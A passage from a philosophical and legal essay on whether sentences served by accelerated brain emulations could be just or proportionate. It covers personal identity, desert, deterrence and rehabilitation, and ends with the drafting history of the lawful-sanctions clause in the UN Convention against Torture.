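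His conclusion also covers only pain of a fixed intensity, and he allows that changes in thinking can make pain more intense. Much of what is bad about prison is not like a constant pain. Missing one's children, giving up on plans and forgetting what home looked like all take a great deal of thinking, which an accelerated prisoner would have time to do. A court could not safely treat the sentence as nine hours, because even a 10% chance that subjective time is the right measure would give an expected harm of 100 years, longer than any human prisoner has served.

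### Thirty years at three speeds

The table shows a term of 30 subjective years at three speed-up factors.

| Speed-up factor | Subjective time | Clock time | How much of the outside world's life the prisoner misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years: children grow up, and parents may die |
| 1,000 | 30 years | about 11 days | 11 days: perhaps a birthday |
| 1,000,000 | 30 years | about 16 minutes | 16 minutes: a phone call |

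At a factor of one million, the prisoner would experience 30 years without seeing their daughter and might struggle to remember her voice. She would be the same age as when the sentence began, and the family would not have had time to notice that the prisoner was gone.

A judge would also have to specify which clock the sentence used. If the prisoner's mind ran 1,000 times faster than normal, thirty years by the court's clock would be 30,000 years for the prisoner.

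### Alone with one's thoughts

In a post on Practical Ethics, Luke Davies objected to speeding up a mind without its surroundings. He was thinking mainly of the pill. If it made the brain run faster, the outside world would not speed up too, and prisoners would be confined to their own thoughts until the drug wore off. Davies had trouble seeing how this could be anything but psychological torture. He assumed that prisoners would not also be able to act faster, because then the state would be enhancing them rather than punishing them.

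The objection would be very strong if the emulation's only contact were with the ordinary world. If it ran a million times faster than a human brain, a remark that took a guard three seconds to say would seem to the emulation to last nearly five weeks. Even at 1,000 times faster, the remark would seem to last 50 minutes.

The prison would also be a simulation and could run at the prisoner's speed, so doors would open and meals would arrive at what seemed the normal rate. This would work for the physical surroundings if the computer could simulate a building as fast as it simulates a brain. But a prisoner also needs people to talk to. If the guards and other inmates were conscious, they would have to be digital minds running at the same speed, and they would live through the centuries too. Filling one guard's post for 1,000 years would take 25 working lives of 40 years each. If the guards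 and inmates were not conscious, the prisoner would only appear to have company. Friends and relatives could visit only as emulations, and uploading each of them would raise all the same questions as uploading the prisoner.

A simulated prison could therefore avoid the total isolation that Davies described, but only if the state put other minds in it. An accelerated sentence served alone would be solitary confinement, which human rights law already limits.

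### Adaptation, pauses and erased memories

The length of a sentence matters less if prisoners get used to prison, as Sandberg thought they might. In his comment at Practical Ethics, he described hopelessness as a killer but thought people were good at finding hope even in minor things. If he is right, a prisoner might find the 900th year much easier than the first.

How much adaptation helps depends on how miserable the prisoner remains. If, purely for illustration, the first ten years were equally bad and every later year were a tenth as bad, a 30-year term would contain as much misery as 12 early years, and a 1,000-year term as much as 109. The longer sentence would be about nine times as bad, instead of 33 times. Adaptation would make the length irrelevant only if the misery fell to nothing. No one has lived long enough to show whether people keep adapting after a century or eventually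 go mad.

A prison could also pause a digital inmate. The philosopher Derek Shiller, quoted in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), asks what would happen if we paused a computation in the middle of an experience for 1,000 years. If experience depends only on the steps of the computation, a prisoner paused this way would feel nothing during the pause and would wake to find that everyone they knew had died. This is the opposite of an accelerated sentence, because the prisoner would miss 1,000 years of life outside but serve no subjective time.

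But a paused mind might still feel something. Mogensen mentions that consciousness might work on a "sample and hold" principle, like a screen that keeps showing one image until the next replaces it. If an emulation worked that way, pausing it while the prisoner was in pain might prolong that pain for the length of the pause. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* describes a view on which some computations are partly defined by their correct timing. If that were true of minds, an emulation running a million times too fast might have different experiences from the original, or none.

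A prison that could erase memories could do something worse by restoring the emulation every year to its state on the first morning. The emulation would then serve 1,000 first years, never adapt, and remember only the last one at the end. The forgotten years would still count as suffering, just as the sixth minute of pain did for the person who believed there had been only five. But, as Mogensen observes, one minute of pain with a false memory of five earlier minutes is clearly not as bad as six minutes of pain. Similarly, an offender who woke with false memories of 1,000 years in prison would have been wronged but would not have served the sentence.

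### Is the emulation the offender?

Roache also doubts whether the emulation would be the offender at all. If scanning destroys the brain and fails to move the person onto the computer, the state has executed the offender and then imprisoned somebody new. Roache rules out the death penalty at the start of her post, so this outcome would be unacceptable on her own terms. If scanning leaves the brain intact, the offender is still alive in their original body, and the emulation looks much more like a copy.

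Philosophers have three main ways of describing this. On the biological view, a person is a living human organism. An emulation is not an organism, so it could never be the offender, however good the scan. On psychological views, a person continues wherever their memories, character and intentions continue, so an emulation could qualify. Two emulations from one scan are a problem for this approach, because both would have the offender's psychology, but two different people can't both be identical to one offender. David Lewis suggested in the 1970s that in such cases there were two people all along, who shared a single body until they separated. On his account, both of the people who woke up in the simulated prison committed the crime.

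In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that we should care about psychological connections rather than identity. He imagined a machine that scans a traveller's body, destroys it and builds an exact replica on Mars. Once we know which psychological connections hold between the traveller and the replica, he argued, there is no further fact about whether the traveller has survived. This suggests that a fresh emulation might deserve as much punishment as the offender did on the day of the scan, even if it is strictly a copy.

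### If a copy serves the term

Suppose the emulation is a different person who remembers the crime as if it had committed it. It would sincerely feel guilty, but it did not exist when the crime happened and could not have prevented it. A retributivist who cares about identity would consider it innocent and undeserving of punishment. An emulation from a scan made before the crime would have an even better defence, because it would not share the offender's intention or memory of the crime.

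If the original stays free, the other reasons for punishing do not justify the sentence. It would not incapacitate the offender, who could commit another crime that afternoon. Any rehabilitation would improve only the copy. The sentence would deter people who cared about what happened to their copies, but not those selfish enough to avoid prison by letting a scanned copy serve the time.

If the state imprisoned several copies of an offender, the total number of years served would be misleading. Ten emulations could serve 100 years each, and the state could announce a punishment of 1,000 years, although none of them had served more than 100. With 1,000 copies, it could reach the same total in one year without speeding any of them up. Adding up the years treats the copies as parts of one offender. If each copy is a separate person, the state has punished many people for one act. Gang members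 can each deserve a full sentence for the same robbery, but that is because each of them took part.

If every copy committed the crime, as Lewis's account implies, then perhaps every copy deserves the full term, and a court could multiply the punishment by making more copies. That seems unjust, since copying the criminal later doesn't make the crime any worse for the victim. A retributivist could reply that the copies should share one sentence, but it is not clear why a guilty person should deserve less punishment because other copies exist.

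### Would the prisoner still deserve it after 1,000 years?

Even if the upload is the offender at first, it might not be by the end of the sentence. Parfit distinguished psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an event or still holding an intention, and it comes in degrees. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of these links. A woman of 80 may remember almost nothing of being eight, but she remembers being 50, at 50 she remembered being 25, and at 25 she remembered being eight. She is therefore psychologically continuous with her eight-year-old self, though few direct connections remain.

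Parfit argued that a convict can deserve less punishment if he is now less closely connected psychologically to the person who committed the crime, and may deserve none if the connections are very weak. His example was a 90-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses that at 20 he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. Parfit thought this man might no longer deserve punishment.

The case is much stronger for an accelerated prisoner. Someone who committed a crime at 40 and then served 1,000 subjective years would have spent less than 4% of their life before prison. Suppose that the connections halved every 50 years. After 200 years about 6% of them would remain, and someone with even less connection to the offender would serve the other 800. Nobody knows the real rate, and it would depend on how well an emulated brain kept its oldest memories. But the connections would fade with subjective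 time, because people change through what they think and experience, so an offender could lose nearly all of them in less than a day of ordinary time.

One reply is that continuity is enough to make the prisoner the same person as the offender. The prisoner each morning is closely connected to the prisoner of the night before, and there is no day when a stranger replaces the offender. The law normally treats identity this way, and it would be hard to run a prison otherwise. However, this reply does not answer Parfit, who agreed that the continuity was unbroken but denied that this is enough for the prisoner to still deserve the punishment.

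Another reply treats deserved punishment as a debt, which stays the same size however much the offender changes. Courts have convicted people in their nineties for crimes from the Second World War, and many people think they were right to. This reply is strong when the offender has spent the intervening years in hiding, but weaker when they have spent them in prison, because it is reasonable to question how much of the debt remains after centuries of punishment.

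A defender of long sentences might also say that only some connections matter. If a murderer still felt proud of the murder after 1,000 years, it would hardly matter that he had forgotten his school friends. This seems right, and it means desert would not fade at the same rate for everyone. But it doesn't support a fixed term of 1,000 years, since the court would have to keep checking whether the prisoner had changed.

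On Parfit's view, a guilty person could escape punishment by wiping their own memory, which looks like a reason to doubt the view. But the state could also use it to justify restoring the prisoner every year to their state on the first morning of the sentence, because the restored prisoner would be as closely connected to the crime as they were then. The state could then claim that the thousandth year was as well deserved as the first. The best answer is probably that the earlier years still happened and count towards the sentence, whether or not anybody remembers them.

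A retributivist could also accept both Mogensen's view of pain and Parfit's view of desert, and would then have little reason to want the sentence. It would contain only about nine hours' worth of pain, but the offender would go through enough thoughts and experiences to become someone who no longer deserved it.

### The "third person" in Article 1

A state could not take the sentence outside the Convention's definition of torture just by arguing that the emulation is only a copy and so is not being punished for anything it did. The definition includes punishment for an act that "he or a third person has committed". If the emulation is the offender, it is suffering for its own act, and if it is somebody else, it is suffering for the act of a third person. This assumes, as before, that the emulation counts as a person in law. But a state that insisted the copy was not the offender would be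 admitting that it had imprisoned someone for another person's crime.

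## Can an accelerated sentence be proportionate?

Even if the emulation is the offender, and 1,000 subjective years are as long for it as they sound, somebody still has to show that a crime could deserve them. The most developed argument comes from Roache's thinking about the Pelka case, although she did not adopt its conclusion herself. It can be set out like this:

1. The severity of a punishment should match the seriousness of the crime.
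2. For some crimes, no punishment the law now allows is severe enough.
3. A new technique could make a punishment more severe without making it inhumane.
4. Therefore, a state should use such a technique for those crimes.

An accelerated sentence needs one more premise, that speeding up a prisoner's mind is a technique of this kind.

### Must the punishment match the crime?

Some people who think severity should match seriousness believe the state must impose the full punishment an offender deserves. Others treat desert as a ceiling, so a court may give less but never more. In *Punishment as Suffering* (2010), the law professor David Gray cites Nigel Walker's observation that many modern retributivists have given up the duty to punish and kept only the right. If these retributivists are right, thirty years for Daniel Pelka's killers might be less than they deserve without being unjust, and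 the state would not have to make up the difference.

Adam Kolber objects in *The Subjective Experience of Punishment* (2009) that a ceiling on punishment alone can't explain why worse crimes should get worse punishments. That seems right, but a rule for ranking punishments could explain it without requiring a 1,000-year sentence for any particular crime.

Roache's evidence that current punishments are too mild for some crimes was that nobody would choose Daniel's fate over his killers' sentence. A bigger problem with this claim is that, by the same test, ordinary sentences for burglary and assault are much too severe. Most people would rather have their house burgled than spend a year in prison, and many would probably accept a broken nose to avoid six months. A state that applied the test consistently would have to make a large part of its criminal code more lenient before it lengthened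 any sentence.

The test is flawed because the seriousness of a crime depends on more than the suffering it causes. Someone who plants a bomb that fails to explode may hurt nobody and still deserve many years in prison. Gray describes guilt as a combination of the act and how far the offender is to blame for it. The victim's preferences don't settle the matter either. Kolber discusses the legal scholar Leo Katz's example of a victim who would rather be assaulted than lose their heirloom jewellery. The law still punishes the assault more harshly than the theft.

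Roache showed that the killers will suffer less than Daniel did. That makes their sentence disproportionate only if punishment is supposed to copy the victim's suffering, an idea she denied when she rejected "an eye for an eye."

### Ranking penalties and fixing the top of the scale

The criminologist Andrew von Hirsch distinguished two kinds of proportionality. Ordinal proportionality requires that equally serious crimes get equally severe penalties, that more serious crimes get more severe ones, and that the gaps between penalties reflect the differences in seriousness. Cardinal proportionality is about how severe the whole scale is, including where it stops.

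One country's penalties could run from a small fine to 20 years in prison, and another's from a year in prison to 2,000, and both could rank every crime correctly. Ordinal proportionality rules out punishing a robber more than a murderer, but it doesn't determine whether the murderer should get 20 years or 2,000. It also doesn't require the punishment to match the victim's suffering. Thirty years for torturing a child to death is proportionate in this sense if lesser crimes get less and equally serious crimes get the same.

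A scale of punishments can give worse crimes harsher penalties and still be unjust. Gray quotes the philosopher Joel Feinberg's example of a state that beheads and disembowels people for parking too long. Feinberg thought this would be unjust even if it were the mildest penalty in the system and every worse crime were punished more harshly. A defender of 1,000-year sentences therefore has to justify the top of the scale on grounds other than ranking.

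Ranking sentences by the seriousness of the crime provides one decent argument for a higher maximum. If the worst available sentence is life without release, a man who murders one child and a man who murders ten may both receive it, although the second man's crimes are worse. Accelerated sentences would let a court punish the second man more severely. However, any scale with a maximum will punish some unequal crimes equally, since someone can always do something worse. A state could also distinguish the two men by lowering the sentence for the single murder.

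Raising the top of the sentencing scale would also affect the sentences below it. A thousand years is about 33 times as long as the thirty-year minimum in the Pelka case. If a state lengthened every sentence by that factor to keep them in proportion, a three-year sentence for robbery would become 100 years. If it left the other sentences alone, it would have to explain why one murder deserved 33 times the punishment of another that was only slightly less cruel.

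Real sentencing scales do drift upwards. Flanders (2010) notes that criminal sentences grew longer and more people were imprisoned in the United States during the same twenty years in which philosophers revived retributive theory. This doesn't show that the philosophy caused the increases, but it does suggest that sophisticated theories of desert do little to restrain a legislature that wants longer sentences.

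### Does severity depend on how the prisoner feels?

Judging whether 1,000 years is too severe requires some idea of what makes a sentence severe. Roache describes retributivists as wanting to impose a deprivation, and says it is hard to determine when a deprivation has to involve suffering. A vandal who has to clean up her own mess, for example, suffers only in a very broad sense.

Kolber argues that the offender's experience matters to proportionality. He imagines two people, Sensitive and Insensitive, who commit the same crime and serve four years in identical prisons. Sensitive lives in constant fear and distress, while Insensitive finds prison merely difficult and unpleasant. Kolber thinks their punishments are equal in name only, and that by a retributivist standard of proportionality, at least one of them has received the wrong amount. He wants courts to admit that Sensitive's punishment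 is harsher, but he does not conclude that Sensitive should serve a shorter term, because there may be good practical reasons to treat them alike.

Kolber mainly argues that nobody should knowingly cause a person substantial distress without a justification. He imagines a sadistic warden who puts something in the prison's water that makes the inmates more anxious, while their sentences and cells stay the same. If severity depended only on sentences and cells, there would be no moral grounds for objecting to this. Kolber also argues that measures such as cell size or the voltage of an electric shock are only rough proxies for what matters. If light people felt a given voltage much more than heavy people did, the same voltage would not be the same punishment for everyone.

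Other legal theorists disagreed. Simons (2009), in *Retributivists Need Not and Should Not Endorse the Subjectivist Account of Punishment*, credited Kolber with addressing an underappreciated problem but rejected his solution. Markel and Flanders (2010), in *Bentham on Stilts*, accepted that people react differently to the same punishment, but mostly denied that this is critically relevant to how a liberal democracy should design and justify its punishments. In a passage that Gray quotes, they argued that retributivists should care mainly about punishment as a communication to the offender, not about the offender's "idiosyncratic and variable reaction" to it.

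Gray thinks Kolber confuses punishment with one of its effects. He argues that two offenders who each get five years receive equal punishments even if one suffers more, because punishment and suffering are different things. Suppose a prisoner serving ten years falls into a coma in the first year and wakes in the last. Kolber thinks a comatose prisoner isn't being punished in the retributive sense, but Gray finds it hard to see how the state could require him to serve those years again. Gray adds that if punishment required awareness, someone who slept nine hours a night would serve 152 days less over ten years than someone who slept eight.

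Gray's best example is a prisoner who accepts responsibility for the crime, studies, counsels other inmates and ends up happier than before. If suffering were the punishment, the prison would have to make this man's life harder until he was as miserable as the others, which Gray calls perverse.

It seems right that Gray's reformed prisoner does not owe the state any more misery, and that Kolber's warden has made the punishment worse. These judgements are consistent if suffering can make a punishment excessive but contentment can't make it insufficient. Neither Gray nor Kolber puts it this way, and a strict retributivist would want to know why suffering and contentment should be treated differently, but the principle gives the right answer in both cases.

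### The same dispute about a digital prisoner

Gray writes that an offender who deserves five years is properly punished after five years in prison, "full stop". For a digital prisoner, it is unclear whether he means five years as the prisoner experiences them or five calendar years.

If severity depends on time by the court's clock, the 1,000-year sentence is a nine-hour sentence and hardly counts as a punishment for murder. An emulation that the prison paused for thirty years would have served thirty years, even though it experienced none of them. Gray's treatment of the coma points towards this view. But a digital version of Kolber's warden could secretly raise the speed-up factor from 1 to 1,000 on the first day of a thirty-year term. The prisoner would live through 30,000 years, yet the sentence would be unchanged by the court's clock. A credible theory of severity has to count this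 as a harsher punishment.

Gray could avoid this result without agreeing with Kolber. An engineer could measure subjective time from the computer's records without asking how the prisoner felt, and the measurement would be the same for Sensitive and Insensitive. A court could therefore define a sentence as a number of years of a mind's activity under restraint, which is objective in the sense Gray needs. Gray could still say that the comatose prisoner should not have to repeat the lost years, because the state had its chance to hold him and the coma wasn't his fault.

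Counting subjective time would make the accelerated sentence severe enough for the argument, but also harder to fit into Roache's "humanity gap". Speeding up a prisoner's mind clearly makes prison worse. Sandberg suggested in a comment at Practical Ethics that people may judge worsening prison conditions more harshly than failing to improve them, because the first looks malicious and the second merely stern.

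He also pointed out that most Western legal systems would not allow a state to put objects into a person's body or remove them without consent. They treat the body as more fundamental than freedom of movement, which is why prison is acceptable and forced surgery generally isn't. Scanning an unwilling offender's brain would run into this objection before the sentence began. An offender who was already a digital mind would have no body to protect, but one could argue that the program and its running speed deserve similar protection.

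For Markel and Flanders, the length of the sentence would have to make sense as a message. A court can use a long sentence to show the offender, and everyone else, that the crime was very serious. But if the offender understands this by the tenth year of a 1,000-year sentence, the other 990 years are not needed to convey it. An offender who has forgotten the crime by the 500th year may also no longer know what the message is about.

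Kolber's view leads to a different difficulty, since it could give the longest sentences to the prisoners who adapt best. He allows that courts may ignore differences in suffering when measuring them would cost too much, and he expects new technology to improve the measurements. In a digital prison, the cost and inaccuracy of measurement could largely disappear. If researchers ever learned to read distress from an emulation's activity, a court could order a fixed amount of distress and run the prisoner until the total was reached. The prisoners who adapted best, including Gray's reformed man, would take longest to reach it. At a speedup of one million, an extra century for the prisoner would take about 53 minutes in the outside world.

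Kolber doesn't propose anything like this. He says that retributivists must either adjust sentences to the individual or give up some of their commitment to proportionality. Being able to measure misery makes the second option look much more attractive.

To avoid these problems, von Hirsch suggests, in a passage that Kolber quotes, ranking penalties by how they typically affect a person's freedom of movement, earning ability and so on. Courts could make exceptions for unusual situations such as illness or old age. Kolber complains that von Hirsch gives no principled reason for limiting the exceptions to such situations. Accelerated sentences raise a more basic problem, because there is no typical digital prisoner to use as a standard. Even the effect on earning ability is unclear. Someone who experienced 1,000 years in prison between leaving work on Monday and returning on Tuesday would still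 have a job, but would probably have forgotten how to do it.

### Years served or share of a life?

Perhaps thirty years is severe because it is a large part of a human life. That would explain why Roache asked whether sentences should get longer as people live longer. If severity is the share of a life spent in prison, then

share = years in prison ÷ total years lived

A 30-year sentence takes 37.5% of an 80-year life but 3% of a 1,000-year life. A court would have to impose 375 years to take the same share of the longer life.

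The result depends on whether the court counts the offender's whole life or only the years remaining. Daniel's mother was 27 when she was sentenced. If she lives to 80, thirty years is about 57% of the time she had left. A 27-year-old who would live to 1,000 would have to serve about 551 years to lose the same proportion. Basing sentences on remaining life would also give older offenders much shorter sentences for the same crime. Courts might accept this for an 80-year-old with a heart condition, but probably not as a general rule.

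Accelerated sentences complicate the calculation further because they add years to the offender's life, and the offender spends those years in prison. The table is for an offender who would otherwise live for 80 or 1,000 years and who returns to normal speed after the sentence.

| Sentence | Length of life without the sentence | Share of all years lived that are in prison | Free life lost |
|---|---|---|---|
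| 30 years at normal speed | 80 years | 37.5% | 30 years |
| 30 years at normal speed | 1,000 years | 3% | 30 years |
| 375 years at normal speed | 1,000 years | 37.5% | 375 years |
| 30 subjective years at a factor of one million | 80 years | 27% | about 16 minutes |
| 1,000 subjective years at a factor of one million | 80 years | 93% | about 9 hours |

The sentence in the last row is the harshest in the table by one measure and among the mildest by the other, because prison would make up 93% of the offender's experience but take away less than a day of freedom. Someone who thinks prison is bad because of what it takes away should find this sentence trivial, while someone who thinks it is bad because of what it is like should find it appalling. Most people presumably think prison is bad for both reasons, and the table doesn't show how to combine them.

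Years in prison also have some value to the people who live them. Owen Schaefer observed in a comment on Roache's original post that most prisoners seem to prefer life in prison to death. A measure that simply adds up prison years as harm would count a prisoner who lived to serve forty years as worse off than one who died after ten. This is hard to believe unless the extra thirty years were dreadful.

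Whether a share is severe may also depend on what everybody else has. A commentator at Practical Ethics cites work by Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu, who argue that what is statistically normal in a population affects how bad a loss is by shaping people's expectations. On this view, the state's refusal to give a prisoner life-extending treatment might harm the prisoner only if everyone else normally lived much longer. Sandberg similarly thought that banning someone on parole from the internet might have been reasonable in the 1980s or 1990s, but would restrict their life too much to be acceptable today.

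### The years that prisoners never serve

Courts in some countries give sentences of hundreds of years, and prisoners die before serving most of the term. Sandberg suggested that a retributivist might take such a sentence literally, so that a prisoner who dies 30 years into a 1,000-year sentence has avoided 970 years of punishment. On this view, life extension or an accelerated sentence would make the punishment more just, because the offender would serve the whole term.

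Sandberg doubted that any court could set the length of a sentence precisely enough to fit a crime, since how bad prison is depends so much on the prisoner's state of mind and on unpredictable events. He reasoned that if the system can tolerate an error of 970 years when a prisoner dies early, it might also have to accept equally large changes to sentences when circumstances change.

Courts that impose a 1,000-year sentence probably don't mean the number literally. A judge who reaches that total by adding up the terms for several crimes usually wants to ensure the offender is never released, or to recognise each victim separately. The sentence serves either purpose even if the offender dies before completing it. Running the offender's mind fast enough to complete the term would make them live through a number that had been symbolic. A legislature that wanted accelerated sentences would need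 to decide what purpose each of its existing sentence lengths was meant to serve.

The uncertainty matters more as sentences get longer. If a court's judgement is out by 20%, a five-year term is wrong by one year. The same error in a 1,000-year term can mean 200 years of undeserved punishment, more than two human lifetimes. Sandberg also asked whether judges who could predict a prisoner's suffering should measure sentences in lost future wellbeing, or in the quality-adjusted life years that health economists use to compare treatments. That would make the assumptions visible, but judges would still have to decide how many such years a murder deserves.

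### Would a longer sentence deter more people?

Punishment can serve purposes other than retribution, so the effects of an accelerated sentence might justify it. The most obvious of these effects is deterrence, because a threat of 1,000 years sounds terrifying.

In a 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the chance of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of punishment. He found little evidence that lengthening already long sentences deters enough crime to justify the cost. In one exception, Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok estimated in 2007 that California's "three strikes" law, which threatened repeat offenders with 25 years to life, reduced arrests for serious crimes by 17–20% among people who already had two strikes. That reduction came from raising a much shorter expected sentence to a very long one,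 not from raising 30 years to 1,000.

People who care less about the distant future have little reason to fear extra centuries. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an offender gives each year of a sentence 5% less weight than the year before. The first year counts as 1, the second as 0.95, and so on, which gives

weight of *n* years = (1 − 0.95ⁿ) ÷ 0.05

If the first year of a sentence has a weight of 1 for an offender, and each later year weighs 5% less than the one before, 30 years would have a total weight of 15.7 and 1,000 years a total weight of 20. The longer sentence would be 33 times as long but only about 27% more frightening. The actual discount rate will differ between people, and many offenders don't consider the sentence at all.

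An accelerated sentence would add a problem of its own, because it is unclear whether a potential offender would imagine the 1,000 years it would feel like or the nine hours it would take. Kolber notes that people are rather bad at predicting their own future feelings, and nobody has any experience of this punishment to guide them. Some offenders might well decide that a nine-hour sentence was worth the risk.

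Deterrence also depends on what people expect to happen rather than what actually happens. *Happiness & Punishment* (Bronsteen, Buccafusco and Masur, 2009) makes this point about fines. People get used to having less money faster than they expect, so a large fine harms them less than they feared without deterring them any less. For the same reason, a state would be tempted to fake the accelerated sentence. It could announce 1,000 years, pause the emulation for nine hours, and get the same deterrent effect with no suffering, since people outside couldn't see the difference. The fraud would probably come out when released prisoners talked. But as long as the threat worked, a state that cared only about deterrence would have no reason to make the prisoner live through the years.

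### Incapacitation and rehabilitation

A sentence that lasts nine hours protects the public for only nine hours, even if the prisoner experiences it as 1,000 years, because potential victims live in ordinary time. If the offender were still dangerous afterwards, the state would have to keep the emulation confined, and the 1,000 years would have contributed nothing to public safety. The state could also protect the public by pausing the emulation, which would cause no suffering if a paused mind feels nothing.

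Sandberg raised a related puzzle about ordinary sentences. If the aim of prison is to keep dangerous people away from everyone else, it is unclear why a court should ever set a fixed number of years instead of holding them until they stop being dangerous, and the question gets harder to answer as people live longer.

Rehabilitation looks more promising as a justification, because people need time to change and acceleration would give them plenty of it, but it can justify a sentence only until the prisoner has reformed. If that happens eight years into a 1,000-year sentence, the remaining 992 years cannot be for the sake of reform, and might undo it.

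A prison would therefore need to keep checking whether the prisoner had reformed. At a speed-up of one million, a subjective year passes in about 32 seconds, so human assessors couldn't hold an annual review while the program ran. They would have to pause it each time, which might not harm the prisoner but would make the sentence much longer in real time. If each review took one working day, the reviews for a 1,000-year sentence would take 1,000 working days, or about four years. A state could speed this up by letting software decide who had reformed, but then no human would have checked whether the prisoner should still be held.

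Even a good chance of reform would not justify a sentence of unlimited length. Roache argues that people who care only about consequences might imprison serial parking offenders for many years to be sure of reforming them. She also discusses a study that linked childhood maltreatment to later antisocial behaviour in people with a certain genotype. A state that cared about preventing crime but not about what people deserve might test maltreated children and imprison for life those who had the genotype. She thinks we find this abhorrent because the children have done nothing to deserve it. The same concern about what people deserve would limit how long a state could hold a guilty person for treatment, especially when nobody knows whether the treatment works.

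### The humane case for a short sentence

Accelerated sentences are much easier to defend as a way to finish punishment sooner than as a way to make it longer. Roache suggested that if technology could achieve the aims of punishment humanely and quickly, this would be better for offenders and society than locking people up for decades.

Suppose a woman with a six-year-old son receives a ten-year sentence. In an ordinary prison, she would come out when he was sixteen. At a speed-up factor of 1,000, she would serve ten subjective years in about three days and 16 hours. Her son would still be six, and her job, home and parents would still be there.

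One of the worst features of imprisonment is that it hurts people who did nothing wrong. Kolber mentions that some critics accuse retributivists of punishing the innocent because they permit the undeserved suffering of prisoners' families. A compressed sentence would greatly reduce that suffering, and it could also help the prisoner after release. *Happiness & Punishment* argues that life after prison is worse than most theorists and legislators have assumed, and some of that harm presumably comes from losing years of work and contact with other people. A retributivist could even see the compressed term as more precise, since the burden would fall mostly on the person who deserved it.

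The most obvious objection is that the woman would still miss her son for ten years, and might be a stranger to him when she returned. Visits could not help much unless the prison slowed her to normal speed for them. A one-hour visit for every subjective month would add only 120 hours, or five days, to the sentence. She would then be away for nearly nine days and see her son 120 times, although he would find so many visits in that time exhausting.

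Acceleration would make mistakes harder to correct. If new evidence clears an ordinary prisoner five years into a ten-year sentence, the court can at least spare them the remaining five. A compressed sentence would be over before most appeals had started. A fair system would have to finish every appeal before the sentence began, and it still could not help someone whose innocence was discovered a year later.

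Some people would also say that the compressed sentence is too light, because missing a child's growing up is part of what makes ten years in prison a severe punishment. A judge who agreed might add subjective years to compensate, but it isn't obvious how many. If half the severity of prison came from missing life outside, and severity rose in proportion to time, the judge would have to double the term to twenty subjective years. The son would have his mother back after about a week, but she would have spent twice as long in prison for his benefit.

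The benefits to everyone else could make excessive sentences more likely. Prisons are expensive, and families notice a prisoner's absence and campaign for release. An accelerated sentence that cost little and inconvenienced nobody outside would remove both restraints, so a legislature could keep adding years with little resistance. The humane case for acceleration therefore works only with a firm rule that an accelerated sentence may never contain more subjective time than the ordinary sentence it replaces.

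A state could make the compressed sentence voluntary, as Roache proposed for her remorse drug. Many parents would probably choose it. But anyone who chose it on Monday would have to live with the decision for ten subjective years, with no chance to reconsider before the end of the week. The state could solve most of this problem by giving prisoners a right to return to normal speed at any time, with credit for the subjective years already served.

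## What suffering does the lawful-sanctions clause exclude?

If an accelerated sentence caused severe suffering, a state could not answer a charge of torture by arguing that the sentence was deserved, useful or even humane. It would need to rely on the lawful-sanctions clause, which exempts pain or suffering "arising only from, inherent in or incidental to lawful sanctions". Most of the argument is about the word "lawful". The final text omits a limit that earlier drafts placed on that word.

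### How the limit disappeared

The clause is older than the Convention. In 1975 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding Declaration against torture, whose definition of torture excluded lawful sanctions only so far as they were consistent with the Standard Minimum Rules for the Treatment of Prisoners, the UN's basic standards for running prisons. Sweden kept that limit in the draft convention it submitted in 1978, but others suggested different limits.

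| Proposal | Lawful sanctions that would not count as torture |
|---|---|
| 1975 Declaration and Sweden's first draft | Those consistent with the Standard Minimum Rules |
| International Association of Penal Law | Those "not constituting cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment" |
| Denmark | Those consistent with international rules on treating people "deprived of their liberty" |
| United States | Those "lawfully imposed", unless "in flagrant disregard of accepted international standards" |
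| Final text | All of them, with no stated limit |

The penal-law association's wording, quoted in *A Recurring Phenomenon* (Karapetyan, 2016), would have prevented most of the later dispute. Under it, a state would have had to show that a flogging was not cruel, inhuman or degrading before calling it a lawful sanction.

*Question of the human rights of all persons subjected to any form* (1978), the UN Commission on Human Rights' summary of 14 governments' views on the drafts, reports Denmark's more technical concern that the Standard Minimum Rules were not a binding convention. The United States wanted to keep some exclusion because it thought it would be "inappropriate and politically unacceptable" to use the treaty against sanctions that one culture practises and another dislikes. But its own wording would have counted the worst of these sanctions as torture.

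In February and March 1979, Sweden offered a UN working group a revised clause that dropped the reference to the Standard Minimum Rules and put no other limit on lawful sanctions. The UN Commission on Human Rights' *Report of the Working Group on a Draft Convention against Torture* (1979) records delegates' objections that the Rules dealt only with punishment for breaches of prison discipline, were not legally enforceable, and did not protect people held before trial. Some delegates wanted to keep the reference or else delete the whole clause as too broad. Several wanted to mention international standards in general, so that "existing or future" lawful sanctions could not frustrate the spirit of the Convention. But most of the group thought it unwise to appeal to general principles when no specific standards existed, and the group adopted Sweden's version by consensus. The clause still had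 no limit in a 1982 UN working group report.

The delegates' three complaints were about the particular document they had been asked to cite, and none implies that each state should decide for itself what is lawful. But the delegates also rejected the looser wording, to which those complaints did not apply.

The lost reference would not have settled the question of flogging. The Rules ban corporal punishment for disciplinary offences in prison, and Karapetyan finds it hard to argue that they cover a flogging ordered by a court. Denmark's version had a similar gap, since a court can have someone flogged without imprisoning them. The loss was more serious for prison sentences, because the Rules deal with prison conditions.

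### Did the clause win over reluctant states?

Many lawyers believe that the clause made it easier for states with corporal punishment to join. Participants at the 2001 Geneva seminar recalled that the drafters had included it at the insistence of Arab countries, according to the Association for the Prevention of Torture. Karapetyan quotes the Austrian lawyer Manfred Nowak, who wrote in 1987 that careful treaty wording was sometimes "a concession to certain Islamic States". She also cites Chris Ingelse, whose book is about the Committee against Torture. He thought that removing the Standard Minimum Rules had given these states an unforeseen opening, which secured their willingness to ratify.

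These accounts differ, since a concession is deliberate and an unforeseen opening is not. The clause itself can't have been a late demand, because it was already in the 1975 Declaration and in Sweden's first draft. If Arab governments insisted on anything in the 1979 negotiations, it was probably on keeping the clause or removing the limit. Even that can't be confirmed from the 1979 report, which doesn't name which delegations held each view. In the governments' written comments from the year before, the United States made the argument about respecting other cultures. The story may still be true, since diplomats often leave their bargains out of the minutes.

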